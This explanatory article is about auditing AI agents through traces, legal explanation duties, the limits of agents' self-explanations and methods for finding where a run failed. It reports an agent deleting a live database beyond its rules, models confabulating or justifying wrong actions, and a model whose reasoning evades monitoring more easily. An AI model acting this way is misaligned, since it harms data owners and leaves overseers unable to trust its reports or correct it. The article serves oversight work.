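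The trace has gaps even with everything switched on. For a retrieved document, the conventions specify an identifier and a relevance score, but not the text. If the shop edits its policy but keeps the same identifier, the trace will point to rules that the model never received. The April 2026 fields for agent runs and tool calls also don't cover permissions, approvals or the state before and after, so the operator has to add these.

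### What a full trace still misses

The log entry for a tool call contains what the tool returned, which may be far less than what it did. When `prisma migrate diff` emptied a developer's website database, an auditor could have found the live database's address in the command's arguments, but could have found the loss only by comparing the data before and after. An agent that runs a script can change a hundred files in one logged call. Important effects therefore need a second record from the system where they occur, such as the database's own log or the payment provider's statement.

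When a long run's conversation no longer fits into the model's input, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary. Suppose a customer says at the start that the manufacturer has recalled her item, but the summary omits this. An auditor who reads the full conversation will think the agent ignored the recall, when the model no longer had that information at the time it refused her request. The trace must therefore contain the exact input the scaffold sent for each model call. The conventions require messages to be recorded in the order sent, but allow recording software to shorten or filter them.

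Reasoning models also generate intermediate text that the provider may withhold or show only in summary. Wang notes that the conventions do not expose a model's private reasoning. Version 1.41 of the conventions added reasoning tokens, but a token count does not show what the reasoning contained.

Outside data changes too. A web page that an agent read in October may be gone in March, and a live credit file will contain new entries, so the operator needs a copy of whatever the agent received, not just a link. Even an exact copy doesn't show whether the data was right. If a warehouse clerk forgot to register a parcel, the trace will contain the wrong status.

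### Tampering, cost and privacy

An operator who answers for a decision usually also controls the record of it, so a customer has some reason to ask whether anyone altered it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. Each entry $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

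$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The sign $\|$ means that the program joins the two pieces before computing the fingerprint. If someone later changes "not shipped" to "received" in entry 7, $h_7$ and every later fingerprint will no longer match. An operator who holds the whole chain could recompute all the fingerprints, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider, such as an auditor or a time-stamping service. These measures protect only what has already entered the chain, and can't show that an entry was true when it was added or that the scaffold recorded everything.

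Full records, at least of text, are cheap to keep in ordinary storage. Suppose a run makes ten model calls, the first with 6,000 tokens of input and each later one with 1,000 more. Because each call repeats the text so far, the inputs add up to 105,000 tokens, of which only 15,000 are distinct. At four bytes per token, a shop with 2,000 such runs a day collects about 150 gigabytes in six months, or a seventh of that if it stores each piece once. Monitoring platforms may charge much more and often limit the size of an entry, so the text is better kept elsewhere.

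Operators also commonly keep only a random sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for measuring delays, but it doesn't help a customer whose run fell outside it. OpenTelemetry recommends that software upload content to separate storage whether or not the trace is in the sample. But content is hard to interpret without its trace, so operators would do better to keep the trace of every run that decides something about a person.

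Privacy is the more serious constraint. A complaint about a refund may mention an illness or a divorce, and a trace copies it into a system that engineers use every day. The operator can restrict access to the content more tightly than access to the times and tool names. The operator can also chain fingerprints of the messages instead of the messages, so that the text can be deleted later without breaking the chain. Someone could still guess a short message and check the guess against its fingerprint, so the operator should add a random value to each message before computing the fingerprint and delete that value along with the text.

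### A record of what happened is not a reason

The record of order 4821 shows that the model received the status "not shipped" before it refused, but not that this status led to the refusal. The model also received the delivery date of 21 September, and it could have made the same four calls if it had mistaken the return period for seven days. The e-mail might mention the missing item, but an agent's own account of its reasons needs separate testing. One test is to rerun the case with the status changed to "received" and see whether the agent pays.

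The policy justifies the refusal regardless of how the model reached it. That justification may be all the customer needs, because she wants to know whether the shop owes her money and what she can do about it. An engineer who wants to prevent the next error also needs to know how the model reached the decision. Laws differ on which of these explanations they require.

### What the EU AI Act requires

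The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system enters service. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, but it requires all high-risk systems to provide traceability appropriate to their purpose. For an agent that rejects job applicants, a log without tool results would probably not meet that standard, though no court has yet decided this.

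*Article 19*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the AAI Institute also notes. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. An operator whose vendor stores the traces should therefore secure access to them by contract.

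These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Annex III includes agents that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, with exceptions for some narrow preparatory tasks. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, and neither annex covers an ordinary refund agent.

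Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. A good trace can supply most of the explanation of the system's role. In hiring, for example, it can show which agent ranked the applicants and whether a recruiter changed the ranking.

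It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose main duties the EU postponed. But the right depends on whether a system is classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. An operator who screens applicants would be unwise to rely on the later date.

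### Explaining automated credit decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. The case concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract at ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient.

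The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet that requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that invokes trade secrets must still submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

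A lender that uses an agent can't satisfy this ruling by handing over the trace, a detailed description of every step. It could instead rerun the application with a higher income or without an old debt and report what changed. Because agents are inconsistent, it would have to run each version several times before attributing a different result to the changed detail. A refused refund will usually affect the customer too little for this right to apply, though the Austrian case shows that the sum alone is not a reliable test. The customer can still ask for a copy of her personal data, including data in the traces.

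In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to creditors whether a clerk, a scoring formula or an AI agent makes the decision. A creditor must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit to a consumer, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating only that she failed the creditor's internal standards or did not reach the required score is insufficient. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor considered. If the refusal relies on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the creditor to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used.

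This is the hardest of the rules for a language model to meet, because a stated reason such as "income too low for the amount requested" must be a factor the creditor actually considered, and a plausible sentence generated afterwards doesn't establish that. A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by having the agent collect and check the documents while a scoring formula with known inputs makes the decision. Regulation B also requires creditors to keep applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months after notifying a consumer, or generally 12 months for business credit. A lender that deletes its traces after the AI Act's six-month minimum could therefore violate Regulation B if those traces contain information the agent used to evaluate an application.

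## What an agent's own explanation is worth

After deleting the live database at PocketOS, the agent gave Crane a written explanation, which Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes at length. The agent wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had not read Railway's documentation on volumes, and it listed the rules it had broken. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that Crane found these rules matched Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules.

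The model therefore already had the rules in its input when it wrote the reply. Anyone with the same text could have written much the same list by comparing the deletion command with the rules. The list may well be accurate, but it doesn't show what caused the deletion, since an agent can have the same rules in its input and obey them. A founder of the security company Mondoo argues in a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, that the agent explained where it went wrong but not why.

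The agent does give a cause in one sentence of the reply, where it wrote that it had deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch. This is plausible because the mismatch came first, but Crane could have inferred it from the order of events. It also doesn't explain why the agent deleted the volume instead of asking him for the right credential.

### How a model explains an action afterwards

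When an operator asks an agent why it refused a refund, the scaffold adds the question to the text of the run, and the model continues that text one token at a time, as it always does. The whole sequence can be written as

$$R \sim P(\,\cdot \mid S), \qquad A \sim P(\,\cdot \mid S, R), \qquad E \sim P(\,\cdot \mid S, R, A, Q)$$

Here $S$ is the text before the decision, $R$ is any reasoning the model writes first, $A$ is the action, $Q$ is the operator's question and $E$ is the explanation. The sign $\sim$ means the model draws the item on the left with probabilities that depend on everything after the bar. The earlier reasoning can influence the action because the model generates the action from text that contains it, but the explanation cannot because it comes after the action.

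When an operator asks an agent to explain a decision, the model generates an explanation that fits the text so far instead of looking up a stored reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's training favours coherent, helpful answers, and both true and false explanations can meet that standard. For example, Hydari and Iqbal's toy refund agent denies about two requests in a hundred without looking up the order, only because the decoder draws an unlikely continuation. If the operator asks about one of these denials, the model may well cite something in the customer's message, such as a missing receipt, even though the same message leads to a different action in about 98 of every 100 runs.

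The agent in such a case is not necessarily lying, because it may not know the truth. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) uses the psychological term confabulation for a false account given without intent to deceive. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found in the 1970s that people do this too, confidently giving reasons for their choices that had played no part in them.

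Chacón Sartori also tested whether models that act well explain well. In one task, the model chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. It could observe little of what its choices did inside the processor, and its actions succeeded more often than its explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. In the other task, tuning a machine-learning program, the effects were easier to observe, and explanations were right more often than actions succeeded, by 30 points. The size of these gaps is uncertain, and they come from only two technical fields. Still, they give operators reason not to trust an agent's explanation just because the action worked.

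### Explanations that follow the wording

If explanations depend so much on the preceding text, a misleading phrase may be enough to change them. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each agent had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new objection. With every tool call, the agent also had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7. Some agents had an extra tool that was described as clearing internal buffers and restoring equilibrium but only returned a message that the reset was complete. Others had a neutral tool for checking the system's status.

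None of the 200 runs succeeded, so the agents had no progress to report. Yet their strain ratings fell by 1.17 points on average right after they used the fake reset. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic".

The agents chose when to use the tool, so they may have used it when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. Comparing the fake reset with the neutral tool partly checks for this. Ratings fell by 0.87 points more after the fake reset, although for GPT-5.1 alone the extra drop was too small to rule out chance. Telling the agents to ignore such wording and report only on the task did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok.

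Szeider acknowledges that the reset may have worked like a placebo, changing something inside the model that the ratings then reflected correctly. Even so, an operator couldn't use the ratings to judge how the task was going. The experiment concerns reports of a state, not reasons for a decision, so it is most relevant to an agent's stated confidence. Szeider recommends testing that confidence in a similar way before relying on it, by showing the agent a meaningless message such as "calibration complete" and seeing whether its confidence rises.

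The way an operator asks for an explanation can also be misleading. Some operators have a second model explain what an agent is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this on a program that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini received the program's latest reading, its estimate of demand and its action, and had to explain the action in one sentence.

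For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to every reading, which pushed the program's estimate off by as much as 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations flagged a problem. At the last step, GPT-4o called an increase in generation "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick". But the fault was hard to spot, because the program's normal error is about 400 megawatts and the explainers didn't have a longer history to compare with. The researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the fault.

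Each model also received 20 cases in which the program had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planning scores favoured the opposite. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The figures in these explanations were correct, but the models presented the mistakes as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The models had not received the planning scores, so they could only guess at the program's reasons.

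These percentages probably overstate the problem. Raval and colleagues asked the model why the program chose the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and told it to leave out the mathematics. They did not try a neutral question and kept no clear record of how they selected the 20 cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would do this. The researchers suggest asking whether the action was justified instead of why the agent took it. They haven't tested this, but an operator can easily try it.

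### False lessons in memory

A false explanation can do more damage if the agent stores it. Some agents write down a lesson after each failure and receive it at the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied logs of such an agent, which ran the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo, on simulated household tasks. The agent failed at least once on 50 tasks, and for 16 of these it kept writing nearly the same lesson. None of its 121 lessons for these 16 tasks named the right object. When it had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, it wrote 14 lessons about a tomato and a microwave, even though it received the correct task again before every attempt.

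The false lessons were probably not the main reason for the failures. When the researchers wiped the agent's memory before each attempt, it still solved only two of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. It solved both at the first attempt, whereas they had taken seven and eight attempts in the original logs. The researchers then used a program to extract failures, such as a command that had no effect, from the trace and gave these to the agent in place of its own diagnosis. The share of lessons that named the right object rose to 86 per cent, but the agent solved only three tasks.

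The paper is also inconsistent about the original runs. It reports that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but also that it needed 7.6 attempts on average to solve them. If the 7.6 figure is right, the agent often succeeded despite its false lessons, and may even have done better with them than with no memory.

If a refund fails because the bank's server timed out, but the agent notes that the customer's card is invalid, it may refuse to pay her next time. A shop can avoid this by having the scaffold save the payment service's error code instead of the agent's diagnosis.

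### Reasoning written before the act

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation because it can influence the action, but it doesn't always. For example, a customer's message may make a refusal nearly certain regardless of what the model writes before refusing. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and their reasons for tool calls may also be justifications after the fact, and that agents may store them in memory.

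Several studies up to 2025 tested models' written reasoning by putting a hint at a particular answer into a question and checking whether a model that followed the hint mentioned it. Models sometimes followed the hint without mentioning it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests are becoming less informative because newer models rarely follow the hints. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, so the test can't show whether its reasoning is honest about anything else.

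Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97. The agent kept to the facts, as most users would want, but someone who read only the reasoning would have been wrong about what the answer was based on. The study also found that longer reasoning was not more closely tied to the answer.

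However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of models' internal computations have found that written reasoning can be a cause of the output in sufficiently large models. How much the reasoning affects the output probably depends on the task. A model working out a refund for an order with three part-deliveries and a discount may need to write down the intermediate sums, which then largely determine the amount. It may need no written reasoning to refuse a late return.

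A new model may also write less revealing reasoning than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the company's more detailed safety document, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

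These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't establish that Astra's reasoning is misleading in ordinary work. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions. But it still concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. An operator who relies on written reasoning to find mistakes should retest that method after each change of model.

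### Explanations as leads

Explanations can be useful on average even if some are false. Mayne and colleagues measured this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases based mostly on real data, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave, and explained its answers. A second model then had to predict how the first would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If an explanation reveals what the answer depends on, it should improve the prediction:

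$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose the second model predicts correctly in 80 per cent of cases without the explanation and 86 per cent with it. The gain is the share of errors that the explanations eliminated, which here is $0.06/0.20$, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the models' explanations.

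Most of the gain did not require self-knowledge. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This small drop suggests that models have a little access to the processes that produce their output, although Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that they have none.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models used for the predictions got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an operator relying on the stated principle would have expected it to stay on course again.

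Herrewijnen and colleagues make a different case for explanations in their position paper of July 2026. They call explanations highly plausible and potentially very useful, even though they are questionably faithful, meaning that they may not reflect how the model reached its decision. They want people to treat an explanation as an argument to examine rather than a report of what happened inside the model. Developers could use it to debug an agent, and customers to contest a decision. Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to undercut their case.

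The two positions are compatible if people use the explanation only to decide what to check. Suppose an agent says it refused a refund because the order was too old. An employee can compare the dates in a minute. If the order was recent enough, he has found an error, whether or not the date caused the refusal. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research that found people are often persuaded by a model's explanation even when its answer is wrong, so he should look at the order before he reads the explanation.

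### Testing a stated reason

Comparing the dates shows whether the stated reason is true of the order. To find out whether the decision depended on that reason, the operator has to change the date and run the case again. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that such checks are rarely part of agents' normal workflows. A lender that has to give an applicant the reasons it actually considered needs these checks more than a shop does, but can use the same method.

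Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. On 5 October, its agent refuses a refund for an item delivered on 28 August and explains that the order is too old. The customer has also lost her receipt, but the policy doesn't require one. The operator suspects that the missing receipt was the real reason. In a test system that can't make real payments, he restores the case as it was just before the decision and has the agent decide it ten times. Then he changes the delivery date to 21 September, which is within the return period, and has the agent decide ten more times.

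The operator must change the date everywhere it appears, including in the policy tool's result and the customer's messages, or the case will be inconsistent. The operator must also remove the original reasoning, refusal and explanation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a model's claims about what would have changed its answer as unreliable, and similarly says that testing them requires a fresh context because the earlier answer can bias the new one.

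Three possible results might look like this:

| Refusals in ten unchanged reruns | Refusals in ten reruns with the new date | Chance of a gap at least this large if the date has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 9 | 8 | about 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 65% |

The percentages come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often randomly splitting the same 20 outcomes into two groups of ten would produce such a gap.

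If the agent refuses 9 times with the original date and 2 times with the new one, its decision clearly depends on the date. If it refuses 9 times and 8 times, there is no sign that the date matters, so the operator has reason to doubt the explanation and should test the receipt next. But with only twenty runs, the new date could still reduce the true refusal rate by as much as 40 percentage points without the test detecting it. Even if the agent refuses in all ten runs with the original date, it has to pay in at least five of the ten with the new date for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

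The result of 5 against 3 shows why the unchanged reruns are necessary. This agent refuses the original case half the time and pays it the other half, so the first refusal may have been largely chance. An operator who changed the date, ran the case once and got a payment might mistake that payment for confirmation of the explanation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that change the input because a model's output varies from run to run and can change after irrelevant edits, even a missing comma. The unchanged reruns account for the variation between runs. To check for reactions to irrelevant edits, the operator can add ten reruns with the delivery date moved from 28 to 26 August, which still leaves the order too old to return. If the agent refuses less often in these reruns too, it is probably reacting to something other than the return period.

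A positive result shows that the agent's decisions in this case depend on the date, but not that the date caused the original refusal, which may have involved random draws that nobody can repeat. It also does not show that the agent applied the rule correctly. An agent that wrongly applies a 20-day return period would also refuse the August order and accept the September one. The operator can find such an error by trying dates just inside and just outside the 30 days. If the provider has replaced the model since the refusal, the test applies only to the new one.

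A negative result doesn't prove the explanation false either, because an agent can have two sufficient reasons. If the item was also a type that the shop never takes back, the agent would refuse the return even with a recent date, although the old date alone would have been enough for a refusal. The operator can check this by changing only the item to a returnable type in one set of reruns, only the date in another, and both in a third.

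Twenty or more runs are a lot for a single complaint about a refund. A shop could instead take fifty refusals that the agent attributed to the age of the order and rerun each a few times with the original date and a few times with a recent one. The shop would learn less about any one customer's case but more about how far it can trust that explanation. If the date makes a difference in only thirty of the fifty cases, the shop should stop sending customers that explanation until it finds out what else leads to the refusals.

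## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

Rerunning a decision with one detail changed works when the operator already knows which decision to test. In a run with many steps, the action that caused the failure may come well before the one that somebody complains about. Suppose an agent takes forty steps to process a refund for an item bought in a sale. At step 6 it skips the page of the returns policy that covers sales. At step 21 it calculates the refund under the general rule, at step 33 it pays too much, and at step 40 it e-mails the customer the wrong total. An auditor who starts from the e-mail has to work backwards through the trace to find the step where a different action would have prevented the overpayment.

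Failure attribution is the search for the decisive step in a failed run, at which a different action would have led to success. A person or a model can propose a step after reading the trace. Testing the proposal takes more work, because somebody has to restore the state before that step, change the action and let the agent continue. Few researchers do this. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), two language models classified 41 papers that analyse agent failures. One model found a single paper that continues the same agent from a restored state, and the other found three.

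### Labels from people who read the trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task a formal definition. They studied teams of agents that answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code, with one agent acting at each step. They define the decisive step as

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

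Here $\tau$ is the run, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The corrected run $\tau^{(t)}$ matches the original before step $t$, has a correct action at step $t$, and continues with suitable actions after it. If correcting any one of several steps would turn the failure into a success, the earliest is treated as the step at which the run went wrong.

Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 such teams in this way. They read the logs and, where necessary, visited the websites that the agents had used, which took 84 hours in total. Each expert marked 15 to 30 per cent of the labels as uncertain, and the three then discussed these until they agreed. They did not run the corrected versions, so each label is an expert opinion about what would have happened.

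The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it received the whole log at once. Its best result for naming the right step was 14.2 per cent, when it received the log one step at a time. On runs of at most ten steps, it did worse with the whole log than random guessing (about 13 per cent against 19). On runs of more than ninety steps, every method scored close to zero.

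Taken literally, the definition nearly always selects the first mistake, even if the agent recovered from it and later failed for another reason. This is because the definition assumes that all actions after the corrected one are also right, and a run that goes right from the first mistake onwards will succeed.

Some researchers cause the failures themselves, so they know exactly where each error is without needing experts to label it. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, the data set Who&When Pro contains 12,326 labels from runs in which its developers replayed the beginning of a run and then inserted one error. An inserted error may be easier or harder to find than one an agent makes on its own.

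### AgentRx: checking each step against rules

A model that reads a forty-step trace has to detect without help that one figure contradicts another. Microsoft's AgentRx first collects such contradictions as evidence. Microsoft Research's blog post *Systematic debugging for AI agents* (2026) describes a set of 115 labelled failures, and a later version of the paper, *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), has 170. Each label marks the first failure from which the agent does not recover, which can differ from the label that Zhang and colleagues would choose. In one of their runs, their label marks a failure of the web-browsing agent, but the team of agents recovered by switching to its file-reading agent and failed only later, after inventing a file path.

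AgentRx converts the trace into a standard format, and a model then writes rules that the run should satisfy. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and the operator's policy and apply throughout. Others depend on what has happened so far in the run. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a claim to check. For a refund agent, the condition might be that the step calls `issue_refund`, and the claim might be that the last look-up of this order returned the status "received".

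A program checks the claims it can verify by computation, and a model checks the rest. In one retail run, the agent told a customer there were 11 T-shirt options. A check counted the options in the tool's result, got a different number, and recorded the violation with the step and the evidence. After the checks, a judge model receives the trace, all the recorded violations, and a checklist of nine possible causes, such as misreading a tool's output. It identifies the first step with a violation that is enough to explain the failure, and it can ignore violations it classifies as irrelevant.

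The following figures show how often the judge named exactly the labelled step, with and without help from AgentRx.

| Failed runs | Median length | Judge alone | Best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents (42) | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (44) | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections (45) | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

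Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves on earlier work by an average of 75 per cent. This is a relative improvement over an adapted version of the method by Zhang and colleagues, which found 18.8 per cent of the labelled steps in the retail runs. The judge alone did much better than that. The additional evidence and the checklist added 13 points on the retail runs but only 2 to 4 points on cloud incidents and web tasks. On cloud incidents, the best version used the checklist without the list of violations.

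AgentRx can also identify a symptom as the cause of a failure. In one web task, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps accordingly. AgentRx identified step 51, where a content filter blocked the agent, as the point of failure, but the run had gone wrong much earlier. Operators can still use the list of violations to decide where to look. The cheaper version of AgentRx costs about 18 cents per trace, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

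### A rule that does not read the trace

A method can score well against labels of the faulty step without using any information about how agents fail. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the run contains. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, the rule matched the label in 67, 88 and 96 per cent of cases. GPT-4o, which read the same runs, did worse on all three sets.

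The rule works because most of these agents failed by giving up. In one run, the agent looked up a customer's details and then transferred her to a human colleague without making the reservation change she needed. Its actions did no damage, and the correct database state could still be reached after the last one. Because no step in such a run makes failure unavoidable, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end.

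They then looked for failures with a point of no return, a step after which the correct actions could no longer bring the database into the right state. A program checked for this after each step of every failed run and found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In a sample of 38 of these, the best rule based on position identified it correctly in 44 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have been right in 42.5 per cent, because the runs were short.

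The three high percentages all come from data that Naagarajan and Streif generated themselves. On the long runs labelled by Zhang and colleagues, the last-step rule is right in only 12 per cent of cases. On their short runs, the best position to guess is the first step, which is right in 16 per cent of cases, whereas the best published system reaches 51.6 per cent. The shortcut therefore does not discredit failure attribution in general. It does make a bare accuracy figure hard to interpret, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting the gain over the best position rule:

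$$L = \text{Acc}_{\text{method}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{position}}$$

The published system gains 36 points by this measure. A method of their own that was right in 31 per cent of cases, on the set where the last-step rule was right in 67 per cent, loses 36 points.

A model may score low because it was not told which step the labels mark, rather than because it misunderstood the run. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge model that the labelled step for an agent that gives up is the one where it gives up, the model's accuracy on one set rose from 41 to 85 per cent. Without this information, judge models tended to look for an early cause. An operator who asks a model for "the decisive step" should therefore say whether this means the first mistake, the point of no return or the place where the agent stopped.

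### Replaying a run with one changed action

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ask a model to name the step where a run went wrong and a better action, then test whether that action makes the run succeed, so they need no labels. Their experiments use OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents answer tickets, pay refunds, cancel orders, send e-mails and adjust stock. A program decides whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state with the correct one, down to the cent.

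The model under test receives the agent's task, its instructions, its tools and the complete trace. It learns that the run failed but not why. It has to answer with one step and one replacement action, and the test then proceeds as follows:

1. The software restores the state before the chosen step by executing all earlier actions again. It checks that every tool result is identical to the recorded one.
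2. It executes the replacement action and gives the result to the agent that originally failed.
3. The agent continues without help until it finishes or runs out of steps. The software repeats this five times from the same restored state.
4. As a control, the software restores the same state, executes the agent's original action, and again lets the agent continue five times.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

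$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Here $t$ is the chosen step, $a_t$ is the original action and $a'$ is its replacement. $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis call the result causal repair and express it in percentage points.

Like the unchanged reruns of a refund decision, the control accounts for the possibility that the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The software also deletes the free text in which the model could explain its action, and shortens other text. This prevents the model from passing the agent a plan, so the agent learns only what the new action reveals.

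### One late delivery, five different corrections

One run shows how much a single step can matter. A customer had asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent, running the small model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took 44 steps. It paid four refunds in steps 39 to 42, e-mailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checking program found one fault, a missing or incomplete e-mail, so the refunds were right.

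Thirteen models diagnosed this run, and their answers fall into five groups:

| Step | Replacement action | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | A corrected e-mail (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | A corrected e-mail (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up one of the customer's orders (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
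| 34 | Look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund 12.26 euros instead of 2.66 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed the changed refund. Its step was only one away from the best one, so a label-based test that tolerates small deviations would have counted it as nearly right. But the correct amount was 2.66 euros, and the agent cannot take back an overpayment, so no run with that change could succeed. With the original refund, the agent wrote the e-mail again and got it right in three of five attempts. By Fisher's exact test, a gap of 3 successes to 0 would arise by chance in about 17 per cent of cases. However, the changed refund was certain to fail, so the only uncertainty is how often the agent would have succeeded with the original one.

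### What thirteen models could repair

Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and chose failures that recur. The agent had to fail the task in at least two of three fresh attempts, and when its action at the first irreversible step was replayed, at most one of five continuations could succeed. Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at +32.3.

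The order of the models in between means little, because none of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, because at that setting they used up the permitted output before answering. When Haiku was given a larger output limit and the highest setting, its score rose to +47.4, which would have put it fourth. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but these rankings are not good evidence that cheaper models diagnose better.

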